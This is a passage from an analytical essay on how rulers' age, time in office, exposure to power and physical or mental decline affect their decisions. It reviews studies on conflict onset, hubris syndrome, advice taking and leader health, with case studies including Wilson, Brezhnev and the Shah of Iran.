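A researcher who compared the two columns would wrongly conclude that old leaders cause over 50% more conflict. Comparing winners of close elections avoids this mistake because, if chance decides who wins, dangerous countries should be about as common among the older winners as among the younger ones.

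Voters' preferences can't easily explain the whole disagreement, because Horowitz and his co-authors found the largest effect of age in intermediate regimes, where voters presumably have less influence than in democracies. Party leaders and generals might also prefer an experienced ruler when they expect a war, but that is harder to check. The difference in samples doesn't resolve the conflict either. Bertoli and colleagues studied only democracies, but Horowitz and his co-authors found that disputes increased with leaders' age there too.

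Studies of close elections also compare two different people rather than one person at two ages. A 70-year-old winner belongs to a different generation from a 45-year-old rival and has probably had a different career. If the winner is cautious because he grew up during a war, he may have been just as cautious at 45.

A voter choosing between an older and a younger candidate should give much more weight to Bertoli and colleagues' result than to Horowitz and colleagues'. Someone who only wants to predict which governments will start disputes may learn more from Horowitz and colleagues, because their data include autocracies and a forecast doesn't require knowing the cause. Neither result shows whether a particular leader becomes more or less warlike as he ages.

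### Why a secure ruler can afford a fight

Tenure could affect war through a ruler's security in office. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) extends Melnick and colleagues' model, in which a ruler gradually replaces the supporters he distrusts and the rest become more loyal. This matters most to autocrats, who reward a small group with private goods. Democratic leaders gain little security over time because they rely on public goods, which their supporters would also get from another leader.

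In the extended model, a ruler sometimes has an opportunity to start a dispute. He takes it if

Ω ≥ Ψ × [Φ(A/σ) − Φ((A + d)/√(σ² + γ²))]

Here Ω is the value of the dispute to him personally, and Ψ is the value of holding office. A is the average margin by which his supporters prefer him to a replacement, and d is the average change a dispute makes to that margin. σ is the usual uncertainty about his performance, and γ is the uncertainty the dispute adds. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The expression in square brackets is the fall in his chance of keeping office.

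Suppose σ = γ = 1 and d = 0, so that a dispute makes the outcome less predictable but no better or worse on average.

| Margin A | Chance of keeping office without a dispute | With a dispute | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 24% | +8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 76% | −8 |
| 2 | 98% | 92% | −6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.3% | −1.6 |

A new autocrat who values office at 100 and has a margin of 1 will start a dispute only if it is worth at least 8 to him personally. Once his margin has risen to 3, the dispute need only be worth 1.6. A leader with a margin of −1 will probably lose office anyway, and a dispute gives him a better chance of keeping it. Political scientists call starting a dispute for this reason "gambling for resurrection".

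But more security doesn't always encourage disputes. A ruler whose margin rises from 0 to 1 goes from having nothing to lose to risking eight percentage points. The model therefore implies that disputes increase steadily only for autocrats who are already fairly secure when they take office.

Established autocrats also put less effort into the disputes they enter. As private goods become a more effective way to keep supporters loyal, the ruler spends more on them and less on diplomacy and the army. He may therefore start more fights and prepare less well for them, even if his advisers are honest.

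Valenzuela Correa and Smith contrast Anthony Eden, who resigned as British prime minister after the Suez Crisis of 1956, with Saddam Hussein of Iraq. Eden had been in office for about 18 months when the crisis came. Saddam had ruled for about a decade when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and he stayed in power after a crushing defeat. But Saddam had also invaded Iran in 1980, in his second year as president, when, according to the model, he should have been cautious.

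### Do autocrats start more disputes over time?

Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested their predictions on 178 countries from 1840 to 2014, using 156,514 monthly records of leaders. They counted a country as a democracy if it scored above 7 on a scale from −10 to 10, so their non-democracies include many partly democratic countries.

New leaders of democracies and non-democracies started disputes at similar rates. The estimates imply that after ten years in office, a democratic leader's odds of starting a dispute had fallen by about 26%, perhaps because leaders deal first with the issues they care about most. The odds for other leaders had risen by about 43%. The table shows the implied change for leaders of non-democracies since the day they took office.

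| Years in office | Odds of starting any dispute | Odds of starting a violent dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | up 30% | up 47% |
| 10 | up 43% | up 68% |
| 20 | up 19% | up 30% |
| 30 | down 25% | down 22% |

On Valenzuela Correa and Smith's estimated curve, the odds of conflict rise until about year 11 of a ruler's tenure, then fall, returning to their starting level in about year 25. With fixed effects for country and year, the peak comes slightly earlier. Their graphs stop at ten years, so they don't show the fall. This rise and fall fits an argument by the political scientist Daehee Bak, who divides autocratic rule into an early power struggle, a period of consolidation and a period of decline, and expects most conflict in the middle period.

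The later part of the curve is weak evidence that an autocrat becomes peaceful after thirty years, because it depends on the few rulers who last that long and on the equation that Valenzuela Correa and Smith chose. The model doesn't explain a decline, since loyalty keeps growing in it. Old age may make the ruler less aggressive, or he may have already settled the disputes he cared about.

The rise in the first decade has better support, but tenure may not be its only cause. The estimates don't adjust for the ruler's age. They also compare different rulers of the same country, so survivor selection could explain part of the rise.

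Other evidence suggests that security in office makes leaders more willing to start conflicts. In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans studied 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, using a method that allows the risk of losing office and the risk of a crisis to affect each other. Leaders in greater danger of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis, and a higher risk of crisis made them more likely to lose office. The first finding contradicts the common idea that unpopular leaders start wars to distract people from problems at home. It may also explain why democracies, whose leaders are less secure, start fewer crises.

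But it supports only half of Valenzuela Correa and Smith's argument, which also requires autocrats to become more secure the longer they stay in power. In Papaioannou and van Zanden's data on Africa and the Near East, a ruler's chance of losing power hardly changed with tenure, so growing security probably doesn't explain any rise in those rulers' aggression over time.

### New leaders as targets

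A leader can also end up in a dispute because another country starts it. When Barack Obama was running for president, Joe Biden predicted that foreign leaders would test him early in his term. Some people believe that Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly because John F. Kennedy had seemed weak when they first met.

Gelpi and Grieco (2001), in *Attracting Trouble*, argue that inexperienced leaders may find it politically easier to make concessions than to resist, and that foreign rivals take advantage of this. Democracies change leaders more often, so their leaders are more often inexperienced. In data on crises from 1918 to 1992, democracies were more likely to face military challenges, and the results were consistent with their leaders' short tenures being part of the reason.

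Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model predicts the opposite for autocrats. An established autocrat puts less effort into disputes, so he should become a more tempting target over time. Their data don't clearly support this, because the patterns in who was targeted were much weaker than those in who started disputes.

The effect of tenure may depend on the leader's age. Calin and Prins report that Bak and Glenn Palmer found a 40-year-old leader was about 41% more likely to be the target of a dispute after six years in office than after one month, while a 75-year-old was about 6% less likely. On average, a 70-year-old leader was 26% more likely to be a target than a 40-year-old. Older leaders may therefore have more disputes on their records partly because other governments start disputes with them, although this can't explain why Horowitz and his co-authors found that older leaders start more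 disputes themselves.

Potter (2007) reports in *Does Experience Matter?* that crises become less common the longer a US administration has been in office. New administrations take time to fill senior posts and learn how to work with the bureaucracy. Potter cites the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, three months into Kennedy's presidency, as an example. He considers the decline in crises evidence against the idea that presidents start them to help win re-election, since crises would then become more common as the election approached.

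Potter's finding may not apply outside the United States. Calin and Prins note that it didn't hold for leaders of Israel or the United Kingdom. Potter mentions work that found no worldwide effect of leaders' experience on militarized disputes. He attributes the difference partly to the unusual American system and partly to his use of crises instead of disputes. Calin and Prins argue that experience before taking office matters more. In their data from 1918 to 2001, the United States got into fewer disputes under presidents who had already held executive office, especially at the federal level. But fewer than twenty presidents served in those years, so one or two unusual presidencies could strongly affect the results.

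What presidents learn in their first few years is a poor guide to how an autocrat behaves in his third decade in power. By then he has had plenty of time to learn, and further experience may make him more confident without making him much more skilled.

### What to expect from an ageing autocrat

Close elections provide only indirect evidence about autocrats. Bertoli and colleagues found the largest effects of age among leaders who were secure and faced few constraints, and few leaders are less constrained than personalist dictators. Horowitz and colleagues also found that personalist rulers became relatively less prone to conflict with age. The two findings therefore seem consistent for the rulers whose personal inclinations matter most.

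A newly elected older leader is often new to the job, but an old dictator may have held power for decades. Age might make the dictator more cautious while his growing security in power makes him bolder.

Wars have started under rulers with very different combinations of age and tenure. Deng Xiaoping was old but new to power when China attacked Vietnam in 1979. Saddam was 43 and in his second year as ruler when he attacked Iran. Putin was 69 and had long been in power when he invaded Ukraine. These cases show that neither youth nor long rule is necessary for a major war, but they don't show how much either changes the risk.

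An autocrat's age and tenure rise together, so someone who wants to know whether a particular autocrat will be more dangerous in ten years doesn't have to separate their effects. Valenzuela Correa and Smith's estimates are useful for this question because they don't adjust for age. They suggest that a new autocrat will probably become somewhat more likely to start disputes over his first decade. For one who has already ruled for twenty years, they weakly suggest fewer disputes.

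The type of regime may also change during that time. A dictator whose party or army can still restrain him is in the group of rulers who tend to start more disputes as they age. If he then gathers enough personal power, he becomes a personalist ruler, and Horowitz and his co-authors found that personalist rulers tend to start fewer disputes as they age.

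## Does holding power change the person who holds it?

When a ruler behaves worse after ten years in power, it may be that only his incentives have changed, as in the models of Basu and of Larcom and colleagues. But power may also have changed his character. A believable promise of a safe retirement should improve his conduct if he is driven by fear of prison, but it won't help much if ten years of flattery have made him reckless.

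In an experiment summarised by National Affairs, researchers reminded elected officials that voters could hold them to account. The reminder made the officials more willing to take risks, but only if they wanted to run again. An observer might have mistaken this response to electoral incentives for a bold character.

Power can also reveal what a ruler was like all along. Thorsen (2020), in *Only In It for Power and Wealth?*, argues that a dictator under threat must concentrate on survival, whatever he believes, and can pursue his own aims only when the threat recedes. A ruler who starts building palaces in his tenth year may have wanted them from the beginning. Ferdinand Marcos won the presidency partly by falsely claiming to have been a guerrilla in the Second World War, long before he imposed martial law.

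### Power and advice

Experiments can rule out this third explanation by giving power to people at random. Several have tested whether it makes them ignore advice.

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) begins with a survey of 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. The participants rated their own power at work, and their co-workers rated how willing they were to take advice. Those with more power were rated less willing to take advice, but the difference was tiny. People at the top of the six-point power scale were predicted to score about 0.25 points lower on the six-point advice scale than people at the bottom. This difference appeared only after adjusting for gender, time spent working together and how good a leader the co-workers thought the person was. The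 unadjusted correlation was −0.09, which could easily be chance.

Next, 63 students estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities. They then saw another student's estimates and could revise their own. The standard measure in such studies is the weight a person gives to advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses $20,000, hears $30,000 from an adviser and settles on $22,500 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. The average weight was 0.45, and it fell by about 0.06 for each extra point on a seven-point scale of how powerful participants felt in their relationships. Giving the advice less weight made final guesses less accurate, because the first guesses were wrong by about $9,100 on average and the adviser's figures were correct to the nearest hundred dollars. Participants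 who felt powerful were more confident in their first guesses, but those guesses were no more accurate than other people's.

These two studies only measured power, so confident people may simply have felt more powerful. See and colleagues therefore manipulated power in two experiments and again found that it reduced advice taking. In the second experiment, participants with more power also gave less accurate final answers.

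Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, found much larger effects. Their participants estimated people's weight from photographs, or the value of coins in a jar, and earned a dollar for each answer that was close enough. Before seeing advice, they wrote four or five sentences about a time when either they had power over someone or someone had power over them. The table shows how often they then ignored the advice completely.

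| Adviser | After recalling power | After recalling powerlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Random earlier participant (107 people in the experiment) | 66% | 26% |
| No practice at the task (132 people) | 68% | 23% |
| Ten practice rounds with feedback (same 132) | 76% | 9% |
| Average performer (199 people) | 53% | 31% |
| Top 5% of performers (same 199) | 56% | 7% |

People who had recalled being powerless listened more to better advisers, but those who had recalled having power did not. Tost and colleagues think experts make powerful people feel competitive. In the third experiment, participants who had recalled having power reported feeling more competitive than the powerless group when their adviser was an expert, but not when the adviser was average.

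However, a dictator is unlikely to resemble someone who has just been thinking about a boss, so people in an ordinary state of mind are a better comparison. In the first experiment, a control group that wrote about a trip to the supermarket ignored the advice 34% of the time, compared with 66% for the group that recalled power. That is still a large gap for a few sentences of writing to produce, especially since the writing seems to have been a weak treatment. When participants in the third experiment rated how much power they had felt in the events they described, the power group averaged 5.3 out of 7 and the supermarket group 4.7.

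Another reason to be careful with these results is that in 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies it, and the finding doesn't concern this paper. But See and colleagues' results, which didn't involve her, are a safer guide to the size of the effect. They point the same way and suggest that the effect is modest.

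Tost and colleagues' fourth experiment bears most directly on character. When they led powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, the participants again gave experts' advice more weight than novices'. If power had changed their personalities, a small change in the situation shouldn't have undone the effect.

### Power and corruption

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let participants divide real money between themselves and their followers. A leader could choose an option that raised his own payment but left the group with less in total. Among 478 participants in the first study, leaders chose such options more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. A second study followed 240 participants over repeated rounds. Those who scored as more honest started out less corrupt, but their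 honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

This resembles misrule more than guessing strangers' weight does, but it doesn't separate the effect of incentives from a change in character well. A leader with more options also has more ways to profit, and so would take more even if power had not made them greedier.

Some well-known findings about power have failed to replicate. In a 2010 experiment, standing in an expansive "power pose" appeared to change people's hormones and make them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it in 2015 with 200 people, the poses made participants feel more powerful but did not affect their hormones or behaviour. In 2016 Many Labs 3, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a finding that recalling a time of power makes people worse at seeing another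 person's point of view. Neither replication tested advice taking, but the second used the same kind of writing task that Tost and colleagues used.

Even a solid effect from a twelve-minute laboratory task would be little evidence of how power affects a ruler in his thirtieth year in office. The effect might build up as he goes unchallenged for decades, or it might wear off, because someone who has always been obeyed may no longer notice that he has power.

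### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, thinks the effect of holding power builds up over time. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a disorder called hubris syndrome, which people acquire through holding power. Owen told The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, that it affects people who had no mental illness beforehand and could be considered normal.

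Owen and Davidson list 14 symptoms. Seven overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, a recognised condition marked by grandiosity and a need for admiration. Five are unique to the proposed syndrome, including using the royal "we", restlessness and recklessness, and being so sure a plan is moral that its drawbacks no longer seem to matter. A leader qualifies with three symptoms if at least one is unique, so two leaders could both qualify without sharing a symptom.

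David Owen and Jonathan Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, and judged that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed hubris syndrome. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they found no sign of it in Truman, Eisenhower, Ford or Reagan. Theodore Roosevelt showed some hubristic traits, but Owen thought he also had bipolar disorder.

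These judgements don't follow tenure closely. Chamberlain, who was prime minister for only three years, was given the diagnosis, while Eisenhower and Reagan, who each served eight, were not. Owen told The Conversation that everyone involved with Thatcher and Blair described a change of personality after several years in power. Yet in the same interview he dated Blair's change to the Kosovo war, in Blair's second year.

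The main objection is that diagnosing leaders from public records and colleagues' memories is subjective. Owen also led a rival party for part of Thatcher's premiership. Colleagues who fell out with a leader may remember a change of personality when the leader had only started listening to different people.

Hindsight makes this worse. One of the 14 symptoms is "hubristic incompetence", in which things go wrong because an overconfident leader has neglected the details. A leader whose gamble succeeds can't show this symptom, however careless he was. If the Iraq War had ended quickly and left a stable democracy, Blair and Bush might have seemed determined rather than ill, even with the same personalities.

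### Listening for hubris in speeches

A leader's recorded words date from the time itself, so they are less vulnerable to hindsight. In *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues (2013) looked for signs of the syndrome in transcripts of Thatcher and Blair. They used John Major as a comparison because he had not received the diagnosis. Owen, who had made the diagnoses, was one of the researchers, so the test wasn't independent of him.

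As Blair's premiership went on, he used "I", "me" and "sure" more often. According to the journalist Gillian Tett, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New markers of political and managerial hubris* (2013), signs of hubris rose particularly after wars, the Falklands for Thatcher and Iraq for Blair. Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013) adds that both used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major ever did.

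But that last result held throughout their terms, including the early months, so it reflects a difference between them and Major rather than an effect of years in power. Either pronoun also seems to fit the theory, since a frequent "we" can be read as royal and a growing use of "I" as self-absorbed.

With only three speakers, patterns can also easily appear by chance. Suppose researchers check 5,000 words, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to rise or fall over one leader's term when its use hasn't really changed. About 12 words would seem to shift for both Thatcher and Blair but not for Major. Two of the expressions that set the pair apart were "we shall" and "duties", which both leaders used less over time, and it isn't clear why a leader losing touch with reality would say "duties" less often.

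Circumstances might explain the differences as well as personality does. Thatcher and Blair had large parliamentary majorities for most of their time in office, while Major's was small and eventually disappeared. A prime minister who could easily lose a vote has good reason to sound modest. The job may have changed too. Brown and James compared prime ministers' speeches to their party conferences from 1946 to 2024 and found that Thatcher's leadership was a turning point, after which prime ministers felt more entitled to decide. This could help explain why Blair sounded more self-assured than leaders of the 1950s, but not why Major, who governed between Thatcher and Blair, sounded different from both.

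Niamh Brennan and John Conroy did a similar study of the letters a European bank's chief executive wrote to shareholders over eight years. The bank had expanded dramatically and then suffered massive losses. Even if his letters grew more arrogant each year, we would need to compare them with letters from chief executives whose banks survived to know whether arrogance was connected to the losses.

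### Politicians who narrowly won or lost

Enemark and colleagues' *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (2016) has a much stronger design. It compared Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an election, using games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. In a typical game of this kind, one player gives another money, and the researchers measure how much the other gives back. Because the elections were close, differences between winners and losers are probably due to the election result.

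Holding office increased reciprocity. This is good evidence that office affects behaviour even where the usual political incentives are weak. It also doesn't fit the idea that power makes people indifferent to others. But reciprocity isn't always a virtue. Politicians rely on it when they bargain over laws, and also when they take a bribe and deliver what the briber paid for.

The Zambian study and the laboratory experiments may have reached different results because the powerful people in them needed others to different degrees. An elected politician gets things done by trading favours, so office gives him years of practice. Someone who recalls having power over a subordinate is thinking of a relationship in which he didn't need to trade. A dictator may depend on his allies at first, then stop needing any particular one of them as he gathers personal power. If so, the Zambian result may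 describe his early years better than his late ones.

The study is a limited guide to long rule. The winners were still in office when they played, so it doesn't show whether the habit lasts after they leave. Losing may also have made the losers less generous, so some of the gap may come from defeat rather than power.

### Do dictators' motives change?

Thorsen comes closest to studying change in dictators themselves. She expected some to become more self-interested over time, because politics cuts them off from ordinary people's lives. She coded the obituaries of about 300 dictators for their motives and noted whether each obituary described a substantial change of motive during the dictator's rule.

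| Change described in the obituary | Share of dictators |
|---|---|
| No substantial change | 89% |
| Became more self-interested | 5% |
| Changed ideology, for example from extreme to moderate communism | 4% |
| Developed mental illness | just over 1% |
| Became more ideologically motivated | less than 1% |

Change towards self-interest was at least five times as common as change away from it. That supports the old idea that power corrupts, but only for about one dictator in twenty. Thorsen calls the result tentative because short obituaries may leave such changes out. Obituaries are also poor at recording gradual change, because a writer with 800 words to sum up a man's life will usually portray his character as constant and may leave out a shift from idealism to greed over thirty years.

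Some cases count against the idea that long, unchecked power always breeds greed. Thorsen classes Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, Park Chung-hee of South Korea and António de Oliveira Salazar of Portugal as clearly not corrupt and as living modestly, though few people could restrain them for most of their rule. Salazar governed for 36 years. These men were not gentle rulers despite their modest habits, and Salazar's secret police, for example, tortured his opponents. But if power had steadily eroded their motives, we would expect at least some of them to have started stealing.

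### Would the change last?

To show that long rule permanently alters personality, researchers would need to measure the same people before, during and after their time in power, and allow for ordinary ageing. Thorsen cites research from several cultures which found that people tend to become more agreeable and conscientious with age. A ruler who is no kinder at 70 than he was at 40 may therefore be worse than he would have been as a private citizen, and one who has mellowed may have done so because of his age rather than his rule. Comparing a ruler with a defeated rival of the same age would help, as it did in Zambia, but this is often difficult with dictators because their rivals are dead or in prison.

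There is no good evidence that holding power causes a lasting change in a person. Even Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, told an audience of psychiatrists that hubris syndrome is tied to the exercise of power and tends to fade once power is gone. If he is right, the syndrome is closer to a reaction to circumstances than to a permanent disorder. There is better evidence that people become somewhat more confident and somewhat less willing to listen while they hold power, but nobody has measured how this effect develops over decades.

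Owen and Davidson's preferred remedy fits this view. The Psychologist reports that they put most hope in political arrangements, such as the American limit of two presidential terms, rather than in medical treatment. A ruler might recover after leaving office, but that makes little difference to people whose ruler never leaves.

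## What do mental decline and illness do to a ruler's decisions?

If Owen is right, a ruler may recover from hubris after leaving office, but leaving will not stop his brain from ageing. Normal ageing is different from dementia or a stroke, and it damages some mental abilities much more than others.

### What ageing does to the mind

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems quickly, from crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. According to *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence*, mental speed falls at a nearly constant rate from early adulthood. Reasoning, memory for events and the ability to hold information in mind while using it decline faster and faster with age. Vocabulary keeps growing until people reach their sixties. The gains and losses partly cancel out, so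 overall scores on intelligence tests stay fairly stable for most of adult life, as *A review of auditory processing and cognitive change during normal ageing* reports.

Researchers disagree about when mental decline begins. According to *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits*, studies that compare people of different ages put the start at around 20, while studies that retest the same people find little change until 60. Comparing people of different ages can exaggerate decline, because today's 70-year-olds generally had less schooling than today's 30-year-olds. Retesting can hide decline because, as *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* notes, people improve with practice even when years pass between tests, and many drop out. If those who are declining drop out first, the remaining group will look too healthy.

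Some of the losses hardly matter for governing. An expert quoted in Fortune says that older people are often only about 10 milliseconds slower in laboratory tests, which is too short a delay to matter in decisions about international finance. Difficulty with unfamiliar problems is more serious. A healthy 78-year-old who has drawn up thirty budgets can probably manage another, but experience will help him less with a new kind of weapon or disease. This is a guess from test scores, which don't measure how well anyone governs.

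Mental ability varies more from person to person in old age, so a ruler's age is a weaker guide to his mind at 80 than at 40.

Dementia goes beyond these normal changes. Park (1993), in *Ailing, Aging, Addicted*, lists its signs as memory loss, impaired judgement or abstract thinking, and changes in behaviour, severe enough to interfere with work or social life. Mild cognitive impairment, which lies between normal ageing and dementia, affects 12–18% of people over 65, according to Fortune.

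Politicians can hide the early stages of mental decline well. Park, a neurosurgeon, notes that very able people can lose much of their mental ability before casual observers notice, and that they often still speak fluently. Winston Churchill returned as British prime minister in 1951, a month before he turned 77, and had a major stroke in 1953. He could still give effective speeches, which he prepared with great care, but he neglected economic and domestic problems and kept returning to the subject of Britain's place in the world. Park attributes this to early dementia, although Churchill had made his name in war and might have had the same priorities in good health.

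### Does illness explain bad decisions?

McDermott's *Presidential Leadership, Illness, and Decision Making* argues that illness changes leaders' attention, judgement, emotions and sense of time in predictable ways. Owen's *In Sickness and in Power* (2008) examines several sick leaders, including Anthony Eden during the Suez Crisis and John F. Kennedy in 1961.

Kennedy had severe back pain and Addison's disease, a hormone disorder, and took a risky mixture of drugs. But Freedman (2011), in *Mental states and political decisions*, objects that Kennedy's health can't easily explain both the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and his much better handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis eighteen months later. Freedman thinks Kennedy inherited the invasion plan, didn't question his advisers closely enough, and learned from the mistake. McDermott focuses instead on Kennedy's meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna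 in June 1961. Freedman agrees that Kennedy was in pain and performed badly there, but sees no evidence that illness led him to any wild decisions.

Biographers often start with a bad decision and then look for an illness to explain it, so they may miss sick leaders who decided well. A stroke is easier to study because it has a date, so we can compare the leader's decisions before and after it.

### Woodrow Wilson after his stroke

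Wilson was 62 and had been president for six and a half years when a stroke paralysed his left side in October 1919. He was trying to persuade the Senate to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, which would have taken the United States into the League of Nations. Park believes Wilson could have won ratification by accepting reservations from moderate Republicans. He refused, and the treaty failed.

In an interview with Estrada, McDermott says that Wilson "suddenly and inexplicably changed his mind" about compromise. Park describes a slower change that began before Wilson's stroke. In a three-hour meeting with senators in August 1919, Wilson made at least sixteen errors or contradictory statements. He was already threatening to keep the United States out of the League of Nations if he didn't get his way.

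Wilson's stroke therefore can't have started his refusal to compromise. Park blames years of high blood pressure and probable small strokes, which he thinks exaggerated Wilson's existing self-righteousness. But that damage built up gradually, so we can't compare Wilson before and after it. The biographers Alexander and Juliette George traced his stubbornness to his childhood under a strict father, which could also explain much of this behaviour.

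The evidence of change after October is better. For about three months Wilson barely acted as president, leaving diplomatic appointments and disputes with other countries unsettled. In December he proposed that his opponents in the Senate resign and seek re-election on the issue of the treaty. In February 1920 he dismissed his secretary of state, Robert Lansing, for holding cabinet meetings without his approval, although Lansing had told Wilson's staff about them and mentioned them in letters to Wilson.

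Lansing's meetings had kept the government running. Wilson's wife Edith, his secretary Joseph Tumulty and his doctor Cary Grayson decided what reached him, and other people wrote many of his replies. Edith Wilson later said that she had decided only what was important and what was not. That gave her a great deal of power, and a historian quoted by Klein calls her "an acting president".

Lockhart and Satya-Murti (2026), in *“Neurasthenia” and the concealment of Woodrow Wilson’s strokes*, explain that the White House hid Wilson's condition by telling newspapers he had neurasthenia, a vague diagnosis of nervous exhaustion that attracted sympathy and suggested he would recover with rest. Francis Dercum, the neurologist who examined him, publicly denied that Wilson had any brain damage. But Park quotes a private report of 20 October in which Dercum diagnosed severe paralysis, probably from a clot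 in a brain artery.

In the spring of 1920 Wilson told Grayson that if he was only "half-efficient" he should hand over to the vice-president, according to the Star Tribune's *Wilson's stroke shows stakes of secrets about presidential health* (2014). Wilson stayed in office until his term ended in March 1921.

### Brezhnev's last years

Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, worked twelve hours or more on most days until the end of 1974, according to the logs his secretaries kept. In *A Riddle Wrapped in a Mystery*, Dönninghaus and Savin (2021) used these logs to check his reputation for laziness.

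Illness interrupted this routine. In August 1968, after a week of working day and night on the crisis in Czechoslovakia, his speech became slurred during a meeting and he had to lie down on the table. In 1972 he spent 46 days in hospital, and for part of that time his staff didn't send him urgent cables. His health worsened sharply after he collapsed on a train in late 1974. His doctors said the strong sedatives and sleeping pills he took left him depressed and sluggish.

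For his last seven years, Brezhnev alternated between periods of better and worse health. Much of his power passed to a group led by Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and Konstantin Chernenko, a long-time aide. The bureaucracy made up for most of his absences, but Dönninghaus and Savin say the system increasingly malfunctioned from the mid-1970s. His failing mind didn't necessarily cause the bad decisions of these years. For example, Andropov and the defence and foreign ministers were the main advocates of invading Afghanistan in 1979, and Brezhnev approved the invasion.

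The historian Roy Medvedev gave a harsher account, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Brezhnev Seen as a Puppet in Last Years* (1988). He wrote that Brezhnev "ceased to understand what was happening" after a stroke in January 1976, and that corrupt officials kept him in power because they were safe under him. Medvedev was writing under Mikhail Gorbachev, when attacks on Brezhnev suited the reformers. Dönninghaus and Savin describe a more uneven decline.

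The public saw Brezhnev's face on television every day. Even before 1975, he would leave hospital for a Kremlin ceremony and then go back to bed. His doctor, Yevgeny Chazov, later wrote, in a passage quoted by The Moscow Times, that it became harder and harder to make him look like an active leader.

### Why supporters desert a dying ruler

Brezhnev's colleagues had removed his predecessor, so they knew how to get rid of a leader. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) implies that they would have deserted him as his health failed. It argues that supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards, which a ruler can't provide after he dies. The model that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later built with Melnick uses the same reasoning.

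Suppose a ruler needs W supporters and can choose them from S people. A new ruler will pick his own team, so an existing supporter has only a W/S chance of keeping his place under him. If h is the chance that the present ruler survives, a trusted supporter who stays loyal keeps his place with probability h + (1 − h)W/S. By staying loyal, he therefore improves his chances by h(1 − W/S). Let G be the extra value of being inside the winning coalition, and δ the weight he gives to the future. The ruler's advantage over a rival is then

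δh(1 − W/S)G

Suppose a dictator needs 100 supporters out of 1,000, and they gain G = 10 from being inside his coalition. With δ = 1, his advantage is 9 if he is certain to live and 4.5 if he has a 50% chance of dying. Once his supporters know he is ill, he has to find another 4.5 in immediate rewards to keep them equally loyal. If a democratic leader needs 500 supporters out of 1,000, and they gain only 1 from being inside the coalition, the same news lowers her advantage by only 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.25.

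A ruler who keeps his illness secret doesn't have to pay his supporters more, but the secrecy may harm his health. According to Medical Xpress (2008), Owen told the BMJ that many leaders had received worse medical treatment because they and their doctors hid their illnesses.

To test the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used obituaries to find out what killed leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. Of 1,048 such leaders, 446 had a chronic illness such as cancer, which close supporters would probably have noticed. They then estimated the risk of removal for 1,473 leaders. A leader who was going to die of a chronic illness that year had nearly four times a healthy leader's risk of being removed by domestic opponents or voters. The risk was about two and a half times a healthy leader's for those who were going to die of other natural causes. The next table separates the ways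 of losing office.

| Change in risk | Lawful removal or retirement | Coup or revolt | Death in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | up 10% | up 60% | up 120% |
| Will die of a chronic illness next year | up 70% | up about 70%, just short of statistical significance | not estimated |

These results show that dying leaders are more likely to lose power, but they are weaker evidence of why. If supporters desert because they see death coming, chronic illness should increase the risk much more than sudden illness, but for coups and revolts the two estimates are almost identical. The theory also predicts a larger effect in autocracies, but the estimated difference from democracies is small and very uncertain. Lawful exits include retirements, so some of these leaders may have stepped down because they felt ill. Some leaders may also have died sooner because losing power meant exile,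 prison or poor medical care.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that economic growth was about two percentage points higher in the year a leader died of a chronic illness. If sick leaders fell because they governed badly, growth should have dropped as they approached death. The two researchers think sick rulers increase spending and make political reforms to keep supporters loyal, and that this helps the economy. The higher growth seems to conflict with Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's finding that growth falls as a dictator's remaining time shrinks. But it could come from survivor selection, if sick rulers keep power only when the economy is doing well. Growth is also a poor measure of a ruler's own judgement when other people are governing for him.

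Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the last Shah of Iran, was dying of cancer as protests spread in 1978, and he lost power early in 1979. Freedman says that he wavered between opening up politics and crushing the opposition, and did neither. Worry about his legacy made him reluctant to risk a civil war. He had kept his cancer secret, and people only began to suspect that he was deteriorating towards the end of 1978. His supporters may have deserted him because he wavered, without knowing that he was dying. Freedman adds that years of poor decisions, many made in good health, had left him with few good options.

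Habib Bourguiba, who had led Tunisia since independence, couldn't hide his condition and had gone abroad for treatment several times. By 1987 he was 84, and relatives and courtiers competed to influence him. He dismissed two prime ministers within fifteen months and reportedly demanded a retrial of Islamist leaders whom a court had spared the death penalty. That November the new prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had doctors declare Bourguiba unfit and took over as president.

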